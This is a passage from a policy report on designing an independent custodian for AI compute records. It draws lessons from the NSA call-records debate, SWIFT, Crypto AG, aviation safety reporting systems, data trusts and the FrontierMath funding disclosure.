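The new leadership has continued to reorganise. In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it set up five specialist enforcement units, including one for the global network firms and one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The new units make it hard to describe the whole programme as a retreat. Also in November, the PCAOB approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% below the 2025 budget.

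The founders of a compute custodian could protect its board better than Congress protected the PCAOB's, for example by having several bodies appoint the members, but a wasteful or overzealous board would then be harder to replace. Fee income alone would not make the custodian independent. Companies rather than taxpayers funded the PCAOB, but the SEC could still cut its budget. The White House budget office also applied automatic federal spending cuts to it, which held back $20.6 million in 2026, although the PCAOB can carry such money over to the next year.

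In the PCAOB's July 2026 *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member said that the PCAOB would focus its inspections more on firms' quality control systems. For compute records, this would be the most worrying part of the new programme. It may suit large audit firms, where one faulty procedure can affect hundreds of audits, but a compute custodian with good procedures might still accept a false utilisation figure from its most important client. The overseer would only find out by re-checking that training run.

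## When security agencies seek privately held records

A security agency can often get privately held records lawfully, by ordering the holder to produce them or by paying for them, whereas the KPMG staff who obtained the PCAOB's inspection plans relied on people breaking the PCAOB's rules. In 2013 and 2014 the US government considered creating a private custodian for records that an intelligence agency wanted to search. It rejected the idea for reasons that apply only partly to compute records.

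### The call-records database

From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collected the records of nearly all calls carried by certain American phone companies. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not names or what was said. At first the NSA did this on the president's authority alone. From 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, ordered the companies to hand over new records daily. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme in June 2013.

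The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could search for a number only after an official had found a reasonable suspicion linking it to terrorism, but each search also returned the number's contacts, usually their contacts, and occasionally a third step of contacts. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), the report of a review group that President Obama appointed, gives an example in which every number has 100 contacts. The first step returns 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third about a million. In 2012 the NSA searched for 288 numbers and sent the FBI 12 tips.

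The number of approved searches is a poor measure of how many people they affect, because one search can extend to people linked to its original target. An order for one compute customer, for example, could also cover everyone who shared that customer's payment card or network addresses. A custodian's release rules would have to limit both whose records a search can start with and which links it can follow.

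The NSA's own rules failed for years. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been comparing incoming records with an "alert list" for two and a half years, although almost 90% of the numbers on it did not meet the suspicion standard. Analysts had also searched for 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively" and blamed misunderstanding rather than malice. The NSA's director conceded that no single person had understood the whole system. For about six months, the court approved each search itself.

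A good argument for an outside holder is that a separate body running the searches could have refused any phone number submitted without an approval. But it would have needed staff who understood the system better than the NSA's staff did.

### The proposal for a private holder

In December 2013 the review group, made up of two former security officials and three law professors, recommended that the government stop storing the records and leave them with the phone companies or a private third party. Each search would need a court order. The group preferred the phone companies. It supported using a single private organisation only if Congress expressly authorised it and searching company by company seriously weakened a programme of proven value.

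Geoffrey Stone, a professor on the Review Group, defended private storage at the Senate Judiciary Committee's January 2014 *Hearing on the Report of the President's Review Group on Intelligence* (2015). He thought the NSA's current safeguards were quite good, but feared that a future official would search the database for political dirt. He believed a government could do far more harm with such information than a company could. Another member, Cass Sunstein, told the journalist Jeffrey Rosen that the risks of private storage did not seem high. Federal rules already required phone companies to keep billing records for 18 months.

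In some ways, a single holder would have suited the NSA better than a group of companies. According to Bangor Daily News' *If not the NSA, who should store the phone data* (2013), the agency's deputy director said any replacement must protect privacy, cover "the whole haystack", reach back far enough in time and answer quickly. Companies kept their records for six months to ten years, and computers could not search much of the data. Stone told the senators a single holder would remove most of the inefficiency. But the computer scientist Edward Felten concluded that the NSA could trace chains of calls quickly enough by querying the phone companies.

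Almost everyone else disliked the idea of moving the records into private hands under a government mandate. The phone companies expected hackers, lawsuits, and demands for the records from local prosecutors and divorce lawyers. One large carrier estimated that a searchable five-year database would cost about $50 million a year. Privacy groups regarded any mandatory private database as a proxy for the NSA's. A Senate aide called having a third party hold the records "a nonstarter", because someone would have to show why a new organisation would raise fewer privacy concerns than the NSA, which at least operated under strict rules.

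Senator Chuck Grassley raised another worry, security, and pointed to recent thefts of customer data from the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus. Richard Clarke, a member of the review group, replied that the NSA itself had just lost more than a million documents. He thought a third party could keep hackers out if it took the known precautions, which most organisations do not. He also thought Congress could pass a law to deal with liability.

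Some critics thought a private holder would be less accountable. In a Privacy SOS post, *Obama proposal to store bulk records with private, third party*, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts noted that freedom-of-information law would not cover such a body and predicted that intelligence contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton would compete to run it. The legal scholar Deven Desai argued that moving the records would change little without clear procedures for access, because the government already demands data from private companies.

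### How the government decided

In *Remarks on Signals Intelligence Programs*, Obama (2014) announced on January 17 that the government would stop holding the phone records, but he saw problems with leaving them with the phone companies or giving them to a third party. Relying on the companies might force them to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. A third party would perform "essentially a government function", with more expense, more legal ambiguity and a doubtful effect on public confidence. He asked for other options by March 28. In the meantime, the NSA would need a judge's approval for each search, except in an emergency, and could follow calls only two steps from the starting number.

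Six days later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, went further. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the chairman's testimony, summarises its findings. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. Three of its five members wanted to end the programme. They opposed making the phone companies keep records for longer, and they opposed having a third party hold them because that would raise hard questions about liability, oversight, security and the gradual addition of new uses.

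On February 5, 2014, the Director of National Intelligence asked industry how telephone metadata could be stored outside government. Blinde (2014), in *DNI wants industry's ideas on storing telephone metadata with non-governmental third-parties*, lists the requirements. The system had to search several companies' records at almost the same time, release records only in answer to an authorised query, and be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Companies had one week to submit a description of what they could offer, in no more than two pages. The office said it would disregard any bid to become the holder of the records, so it was seeking only technology at this stage and leaving the choice of holder for later.

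By late March 2014, the Obama administration had decided that the phone companies should hold the records. *The Administration's Proposal for Ending the Section 215 Bulk Telephony Metadata Program* (2014) called for them to keep the records only for as long as they already did. Except in emergencies, a judge would have to approve each number before the government could search for it, and the results would be limited to records within two steps of that number. The court could also order the companies to deliver results promptly and in a usable format, which removed much of the practical case for a central holder. Congress passed a similar arrangement in June 2015.

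### Why the custodian lost

The custodian had no strong supporter. Even the review group treated it as a fallback in case searches at the companies failed, and nobody showed that they would fail. The custodian would also have duplicated records that the companies already had. The database had produced only 12 tips in a year, so it was difficult to justify a new institution to preserve it.

The phone-records custodian would also have existed mainly to serve one user, the NSA. If the NSA wanted the database, set its technical requirements and sent all the queries, the public had little reason to see the custodian as independent. A compute custodian could serve several kinds of users, such as trade regulators, accident investigators and economists, and could publish national totals. That would give it allies if a security agency pressed it for more data.

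Compute records also need checking, whereas call records do not, because a phone company gains nothing by hiding that one customer called another. The 2014 debate therefore did not test the case for a custodian that verifies providers' figures and adds up the parts of split training runs. Obama's objections about cost, legal status and public confidence still apply.

Leaving the records with the companies did not work especially well either. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new system since 2015, because some phone companies had sent data it had no authority to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019. The privacy board later found that the system had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The companies apparently sent the extra data because of a technical error, so a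 custodian would need software that checks each reply against the order before it is sent.

### SWIFT and the US Treasury

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment instructions between them. By 2006 nearly 8,000 financial institutions used it. The messages include names, account numbers and amounts. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury served secret subpoenas on SWIFT's American operation, which held a copy of the messages, and SWIFT complied.

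SWIFT said it could not pick out individual customers' messages, so it handed over large blocks of data, which the Treasury searched in a separate database. A compute custodian should be able to search its own records, because if it cannot extract one customer's file, an agency seeking that file may demand all of its records.

In 2003 SWIFT's executives wanted to end the arrangement, and senior American officials persuaded them to continue by offering more controls. SWIFT representatives could watch searches as they happened and stop any that seemed improper. Booz Allen Hamilton audited the programme, although civil liberties groups doubted that a large intelligence contractor could be independent. The central banks that supervised SWIFT had known about the subpoenas since 2002, but considered them irrelevant to their task of protecting financial stability. An overseer may therefore know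 about a large release of records and do nothing because its mandate does not cover it.

The *New York Times* disclosed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator found that autumn that SWIFT had broken the country's data protection law, though it closed the case in SWIFT's favour two years later. The most important change came at the end of 2009, when SWIFT stopped copying messages between European banks to the United States and began storing them only in Europe, so the Treasury needed Europe's cooperation to get them.

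The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. Under the revised agreement:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each request for data is necessary and as narrow as possible.
- The Treasury may search the data only for terrorism cases, and each search needs existing evidence of a link to terrorism.
- Independent overseers, one of whom the European Commission appoints, can question and block searches.
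- The Treasury must delete data it has not extracted within five years.

Europol's data protection inspectors visited in November 2010 and found that the agency had approved all four requests it had received. The requests were nearly identical and too general for anyone to judge whether they were necessary. American officials had given some Europol staff further details orally, on condition that they took no notes, so the inspectors could not check the reasons for approval. A later inspection found better paperwork, but the agreement still led to large, regular transfers of data.

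Europol also had a conflict of interest, because it could ask the Treasury for leads from the same database. Outside scrutiny was limited too. When a member of the European Parliament sought one of the inspectors' reports, the United States refused to let even the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, read it.

The overseers who watched the searches seem to have been a better safeguard. They could see the stated reason for each search and act before an analyst used the result. According to the joint reviews by the EU and the United States, they questioned some searches and blocked a small number. The low number could mean that analysts followed the rules or that the overseers were lenient. The overseers also had no control over how much data reached the Treasury. The Commission's appointee needed agreement and a security clearance from the United States.

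Moving the data did more than any of these checks to give Europe a say, because the United States then had to negotiate for records it had previously obtained by order. But the move could not guarantee European control over the data. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents alleged that the NSA had also accessed SWIFT's systems directly. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept it in force.

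### Crypto AG

Unlike SWIFT, the Swiss company Crypto AG hid who owned it. It sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had bought the company in 1970. The agencies weakened many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

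Long before the purchase, the founder, Boris Hagelin, had an informal understanding with American intelligence about which countries could buy his best machines. It dated from the 1950s, and the CIA later paid him to continue it. Most employees never knew of the CIA's involvement. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he did not know who owned the company. Some engineers noticed weaknesses in the machines, and in 1977 the company dismissed one who had fixed them for a customer. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993.

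Crypto AG was a supplier and never held its customers' records, but a compute custodian would also depend on suppliers for its database software, its network sensors and perhaps its building security. An agency that controlled one of those suppliers would not need to influence the trustees to get the records. Cankaya's network tap partly addresses this risk by letting the operator check everything the device sends out. A custodian could ask its own suppliers for a similar check and for the right to have outside engineers inspect the code.

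### The Airlines Reporting Corporation

The Airlines Reporting Corporation, owned by a group of large airlines, settles payments between airlines and travel agencies, so it holds records of tickets that the agencies sell. In 2025 the news sites The Lever and 404 Media revealed that the company was selling access to these records, which contained passengers' names, itineraries and payment details, to US government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection. Officials could search the records without a warrant. Under its contract, Customs and Border Protection was not to name the company as its source unless a court forced it to.

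One purchase by Customs and Border Protection cost about $11,000. If other contracts were similar, the money can hardly have mattered to the airlines, so a custodian's founders should not assume that good funding will stop it from selling records. The sale may have looked like an ordinary use of data the company already had. In November 2025, after members of Congress objected, the company told them it would close the programme by the end of the year. Press coverage and political pressure ended the programme without a court ruling against the sales.

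The U.S. Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer computing or communication services to the public from voluntarily disclosing customer records to the government. The ban covers cloud providers but probably not a custodian that only receives their reports, so moving records from a provider to a custodian could make them easier for an agency to buy. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying several kinds of data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not vote on it.

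### Four routes to the records

Capturing the custodian is one of several ways a security agency can get records against the founders' wishes. An agency can order their release, buy the data, secretly control the custodian or a supplier, or persuade staff to help voluntarily. A charter, meaning the custodian's founding rules, offers very different protection against each.

| Route | Example | What a charter can do | What it cannot stop |
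|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | SWIFT before 2010; the NSA's call records | Limit what the custodian holds; make it contest doubtful orders | A valid order, or secrecy about it |
| Purchase | Airlines Reporting Corporation | Ban sales and paid work for agencies | Owners who rewrite the charter; sales by others who hold the data |
| Secret ownership | Crypto AG | Require checks on owners, donors and suppliers | A front that passes the checks |
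| Voluntary help | Phone company staff at the FBI | Require a written order, two approvals and a log | An employee who passes on information privately |

Of the ways a security agency could obtain records, purchase is the easiest to block. The custodian's charter could forbid it to sell records or take any payment from a security agency, and an auditor could check its accounts for such payments. The ban should also cover analysis, because an agency could otherwise buy a report containing the same facts. The founders would have to make the clause hard to amend, for instance by requiring the consent of a court or of representatives of the compute customers.

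The FBI's dealings with phone companies show how voluntary help can become routine. From 2003 to 2008, employees of several phone companies worked inside an FBI office and searched their employers' records on agents' behalf. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that agents had asked for records by email, by phone and on sticky notes. The FBI had also issued more than 700 letters that typically claimed an emergency and promised a subpoena later, often when nobody was preparing one. The companies' employees sometimes gave agents a "sneak peek" by telling them whether a search would find anything useful.

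A charter could ban most of this. The custodian should not let its staff work in an agency's office, and its software should not open a customer's file without an order's reference number. Companies can refuse agencies even under pressure. After 2001, the phone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court's approval, while other large companies cooperated. The custodian would still need an exception for real emergencies, with a judge reviewing each use within a few days.

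Compulsion is harder to resist, because no private charter overrides a valid order. The charter can limit what an order reaches by having the custodian delete login histories early or never collect them, and it can set aside money for lawyers. But only a legislature can raise the standard an agency has to meet or limit the secrecy around an order. Peter Swire, another member of the review group, told the senators that nondisclosure orders in organised crime cases often last 45 or 60 days. Those attached to the FBI's national security letters, which need no judge's approval, were either permanent or came up for review after 50 years. The group recommended a limit of 180 days unless a judge renewed the order, and wanted recipients to be free to publish how many orders they had received. Congress has since required the FBI to review its secrecy orders periodically, but customers may still wait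 years to learn that their records were released.

Keeping the records abroad, as SWIFT did, would help only if the custodian were also outside American jurisdiction, because a court can order an American custodian to produce records it controls in another country. A foreign custodian would still be subject to its host country's security agencies, and Crypto AG's history shows the risk of relying on a country's reputation for neutrality.

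A charter does least to prevent secret ownership, because everyone who signs it may be honest and still not know who controls a donor or a software supplier. Drawing trustees and inspectors from several countries would make the deception harder to maintain. Limiting the data that any one supplier's equipment can access would reduce the damage if the deception succeeded.

Agencies can also change how they obtain records. Hagelin's company went from informal cooperation to paid cooperation to secret ownership, and the NSA's call-records programme went from presidential authority to court orders. A custodian that refuses to sell its data may therefore receive a subpoena instead. Its customers would still be better off, because a subpoena names the records sought and the custodian can challenge it in court.

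## The record of data trusts and independent data holders

Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has run a system for pilots to report their own mistakes. It protects them by destroying their names, so that a subpoena cannot recover them. The system is one of the longest-running examples of an outside body holding an industry's sensitive data. Most of the others are younger and have done worse, including the best-known plan for a data trust.

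### Reports without names

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

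The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in May 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

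NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then cuts off the top strip of the form, which carries the name and address, and sends the strip back to the reporter. It destroys the original and keeps only an anonymous version. The returned strip proves that the person filed a report, so NASA does not need to keep a list of who did.

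Proof of having reported a violation can save a pilot from a penalty. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases of incompetence.

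By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2.07 million reports, more than 106,000 of them in that year. It had sent 7,436 safety alerts to airports, the FAA and others, but it cannot make anyone act on them. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge a painted X. Security agencies have shown little interest in the database. NASA ran about 230 searches on request between 2014 and 2023. The FAA asked for 58 of them, airlines for 43, and the military and the Department of Homeland Security for one each.

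NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. This is the agency's own claim, but it is probably true, because pilots and their unions would have had strong reason to publicise a breach.

The reports are much less useful as statistics. A rise in reports about one airport may mean the airport has become more dangerous or more pilots there are reporting. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article on an aviation safety site, warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of risk. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, according to AOPA, and analysts choose which ones.

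A compute custodian could not remove names for its main task, because a regulator needs to know who trained a model. Removing the name from the invented record would also do little to hide the company, since few companies rent 20,000 chips for 90 days. But the custodian's founders could copy the immunity. A provider that found it had under-reported a training run by mistake could avoid a fine by correcting the figure within ten days, while a deliberately false report could still be punished.

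### Flight data at MITRE

The second aviation system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), holds data from aircraft as well as reports from people. Airlines record large amounts of data on each flight, but a single airline may see a dangerous pattern too rarely to recognise it. The FAA and the industry launched ASIAS in 2007 to pool the data. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds it.

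The FAA (2020) told Congress that companies would not share sensitive data until the group had agreed on how to protect it. MITRE removes identifying details, such as the aircraft's tail number, when it receives the data. It can combine flight data with radar tracks and written safety reports, so analysts can see what happened on a flight without learning which airline flew it. A board of FAA and industry representatives authorises studies, and the participants have agreed to use the data only to find and fix safety problems that affect the whole system.

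The law supports this agreement. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using flight data from an approved airline programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A 2012 statute exempts such voluntarily submitted safety data from freedom-of-information requests.

ASIAS began with fewer than a million flight records. By 2020 it had access to more than 31 million, along with 500,000 safety reports. By then, 45 commercial carriers were taking part, including all the major American airlines. There has been no widely reported leak.

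Airlines also benefit from taking part, because they can compare their own operations with an anonymous average. The business aviation association NBAA says the benefit is greatest for small operators that do not fly enough to judge their own risks. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reported that the cost to business jet operators was minimal and security was tight when they began to join.

Compute providers might also like to know how their utilisation compares with their competitors', but an average hides each company's figure only if enough companies contribute. No airline can work out another's figure from a total covering 45 of them, but if only three cloud companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the sum of the other two.

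MITRE would also be a controversial choice for compute records because it runs a research centre for the Defense Department. Airlines have little reason to worry about this, but a foreign company renting American chips might worry a great deal.

The aviation systems are weaker evidence about agency capture than their long records suggest. The FAA funds both, but it also needs both to keep reporters' identities confidential, because pilots and airlines could stop reporting if the FAA learned their names and punished them. A security agency that wants one customer's login history may never need that customer's cooperation again, so it has less reason to protect the custodian's reputation.

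### What trustees add to a contract

A provider and a custodian could put all their release rules into a contract, but they could also agree to change them. A customer who was not a party to the contract would usually have no right to enforce it.

In a legal trust, the trustees must act in the beneficiaries' interests and may not profit from their position without permission. Beneficiaries can sue even though they signed nothing, and a court can replace a trustee. If a custodian sold a login history to an intelligence agency, a customer who was a beneficiary could claim the sale price without proving a loss. In a contract case, the customer would normally have to prove how much it had lost, which would be very difficult if the agency kept its use of the data secret.

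Trust law developed around property such as land and money, and English courts do not generally treat information as property. To get around this, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their legal rights over data, rather than the data itself, and choose between competing trusts. Competing trusts would work badly for compute records if customers spread themselves over several of them, because no trust could then see every part of a training run that had been split up.

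The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, defines a data trust more broadly, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". It ran three pilots with UK government money between December 2018 and March 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one concerned sharing video and audio recordings of wildlife to help reduce the illegal wildlife trade, and another concerned data on food waste. The third concerned energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars in the London borough of Greenwich.

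The pilots ran for about four months and tested whether a data trust would be useful and how it might work. That was too short to show whether trustees would keep refusing requests from a powerful company or a police force. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which draws on the pilots, suggests that trusts may be most valuable where there are many data providers, many possible uses and different views about how to use the data. Compute records fit the last two conditions better than the first, because a few companies own most of the chips.

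### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

The best-known attempt to set up a data trust was by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. Residents worried about surveillance, and in October 2018 the company proposed an independent trust. It would have analysed, approved and monitored all data collection in the area, including the company's own, according to Engadget's *Toronto is reining in Sidewalk Labs’ smart city dream* (2019), which calls the trust one of the project's most divisive ideas.

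The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser that month. She had wanted everyone who collected data to strip out identities immediately, but Sidewalk Labs said it could not force other companies to do so and the trust would decide. Another difficulty, according to the law scholar Scassa, is that the trust was to govern "urban data", a new category from the company's own plan. Lawyers would have had to work out how it fitted with existing privacy law.

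Botero Arcila (2025) describes the trust's slow introduction and a lack of information as part of the rise in local concern about the project. In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust and agreed that a government body would decide how to manage the data, according to The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*. It also cut the project from 190 acres to 12, then abandoned it in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty.

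Since the trust never opened, its failure is not evidence about whether trustees can resist pressure. It does suggest that a company should not design the body that oversees it, especially once the public is suspicious. Cloud companies that offered to set up a compute custodian would probably meet the same distrust, even if their rules were good.

### Few takers in the European Union

The European Union tried to create a market of neutral data holders. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers businesses that help others share data ("data intermediation services"). These businesses must notify a national authority and keep the intermediary service in a separate legal entity, and they may not use the data for their own purposes.

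SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services* reports that only 27 providers registered, although officials had expected 100 to 150. SealMetrics is a software vendor, so its figures deserve some caution, but uptake was almost certainly poor. The rules made it hard for an intermediary to earn enough to survive, because a neutral holder cannot make money from the data and must rely on fees from companies that could often share it without help.

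In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for data intermediaries in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use an official label. Providers would no longer need a separate legal entity. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the package creates "a lighter trust architecture" and shifts power towards companies that hold data. The final terms were still open in June 2026, when two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report that added new rules on intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

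A compute custodian would not have to find customers if the law required companies to report to it. But it would have the same funding problem, because every rule that keeps it neutral also removes a source of income. Dropping the requirement for a separate entity would also be a mistake for compute, since a cloud company could then run the custodian as one of its departments.

### Social Science One and Facebook's data

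In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to give researchers access to Facebook's data. Charitable foundations paid for the research so that Facebook could not choose the projects or control the results. This arrangement dealt fairly well with financial dependence on Facebook, but the company was still the only source of the data.

The main dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the announcement. It covered web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, with counts of views, clicks and reactions. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset left out American users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country (The New York Times, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021). A study that used the data to examine how Americans respond to false news could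 therefore have described only the politically engaged half of Facebook's American users.

Facebook said the omission was accidental, and there is no good evidence that it was deliberate. The data had been in use for 19 months by then. King said dozens of papers had relied on it, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Some may have needed little correction. Allen and colleagues had published a research note using the data only weeks earlier, and had to work out how the error affected their results.

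Fabio Giglietto, an outside researcher, first found the flaw in the data Facebook had given researchers, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget explains that the flaw came to light because Facebook had published a separate transparency report that August, which outsiders could compare with the dataset. Another researcher, Cody Buntain, told a newspaper that researchers should have demanded more proof that the data was valid.

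A compute custodian could make the same mistake even if providers are honest. If the reporting software left one type of chip out of every report, the records would still be consistent and pass all of the custodian's internal checks. Comparing the records with electricity bills or chip purchases would be more likely to reveal the gap, and the custodian should do this in its first months, before regulators rely on the totals.

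### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The research nonprofit Epoch AI depended on a company for money and shared with that company the data it was meant to keep secret. Its FrontierMath test is a collection of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. The answers have to be kept from developers, because if a model is trained on them, its score no longer shows how well it can reason.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time but did not say that OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that the sponsor was an AI company. The issue became public in January 2025 through the online discussion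 *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch first replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material, and one commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing.

Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had communicated poorly. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to others, and had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work.

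There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The difference does not prove OpenAI's score wrong, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power. But Epoch published a result that embarrassed its sponsor, which counts against the view that OpenAI's money had captured it.

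The contract was probably a bigger problem than the money, because it let OpenAI decide when Epoch revealed the relationship. Readers therefore could not take the relationship into account when they first judged the benchmark. A law that sets up a compute custodian should require it to publish the names of all its funders and everyone with access to its data before it accepts any records, and should void any contract that prevents this.

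### Secret entries in the EU's data-centre database

Industry can also influence a record holder by helping to write its release rules. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a database each year. A few hundred AI chips and their servers are enough to reach that threshold, so the database should cover almost every site that matters for AI. It belongs to the European Commission, so it is not independently held, but it is one of the closest existing examples of a central store of data-centre records.

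*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the European Commission and national governments to keep each data centre's entry confidential, so the public sees only national and EU totals. The regulation classifies the entries as commercially sensitive, which gives officials a reason to refuse freedom-of-information requests.

Reports that companies obtained this clause are well sourced. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) compares the Commission's December 2023 draft with comments from Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope. The draft already said that the Commission would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, both organisations proposed the same article making all individual entries confidential, and the final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes DigitalEurope's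 concern about "access requests from competitors and NGOs".

The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal and that the text it adopted reflected the comments it received. The regulation also gives a legal reason, which is that the parent directive protects trade secrets and calls for a public database "on an aggregated level". Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

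This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most of the cases in earlier sections. The companies asked for a specific change, and the regulator made it. It is less clear whether the change harmed the public. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their entries. But secrecy did not bring good compliance. Only 36% of eligible data centres had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, many operators withheld data even from the confidential database because they regarded it as a business secret.

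Thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the confidentiality clause in May 2026 (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). On 21 September 2026 the Commission instead proposed a narrow exception (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). From 2027 each data centre would get a public label with classes for energy and water efficiency, and everything not on the label would stay confidential, as the law firm Philip Lee explains. An efficiency class does not show how much electricity a site uses. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) noted that the scheme kept the confidentiality clause and that members of the Parliament had until 9 November to object. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports had meanwhile taken the matter to the committee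 that oversees the treaty (*Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026).

The dispute is awkward for a compute custodian, which would also promise confidentiality. Secrecy is easier to defend for a customer's login history than for a building's yearly water use, so the law should specify field by field what the public may see. The custodian also needs access to other bodies' records. An EU custodian, for example, would want the energy entries to check providers' claims, but the current clause does not provide for sharing them with it. Even with access, the custodian could not tell from a yearly total whether one 90-day training run had happened as the provider described.

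### Why some lasted

| Body | What contributors gain | Can a report lead to punishment? | How outsiders can check the data | Main funder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Relief from some penalties | Rarely | Hardly at all, once NASA destroys the originals | The FAA | Running since 1976 |
| ASIAS | Comparison with an industry average | Only for crimes or deliberate acts | MITRE can compare several sources | The FAA | Running since 2007 |
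| Social Science One | Research and good publicity | No | By comparison with Facebook's other publications | Foundations | A serious error lasted 19 months |
| FrontierMath | A hard test for AI models | No | Tests on withheld problems | OpenAI | Continues, with fuller disclosure |
| EU data-centre database | Little | Yes, under national law | Hardly at all for individual sites | Governments | 36% of sites reported by April 2026 |

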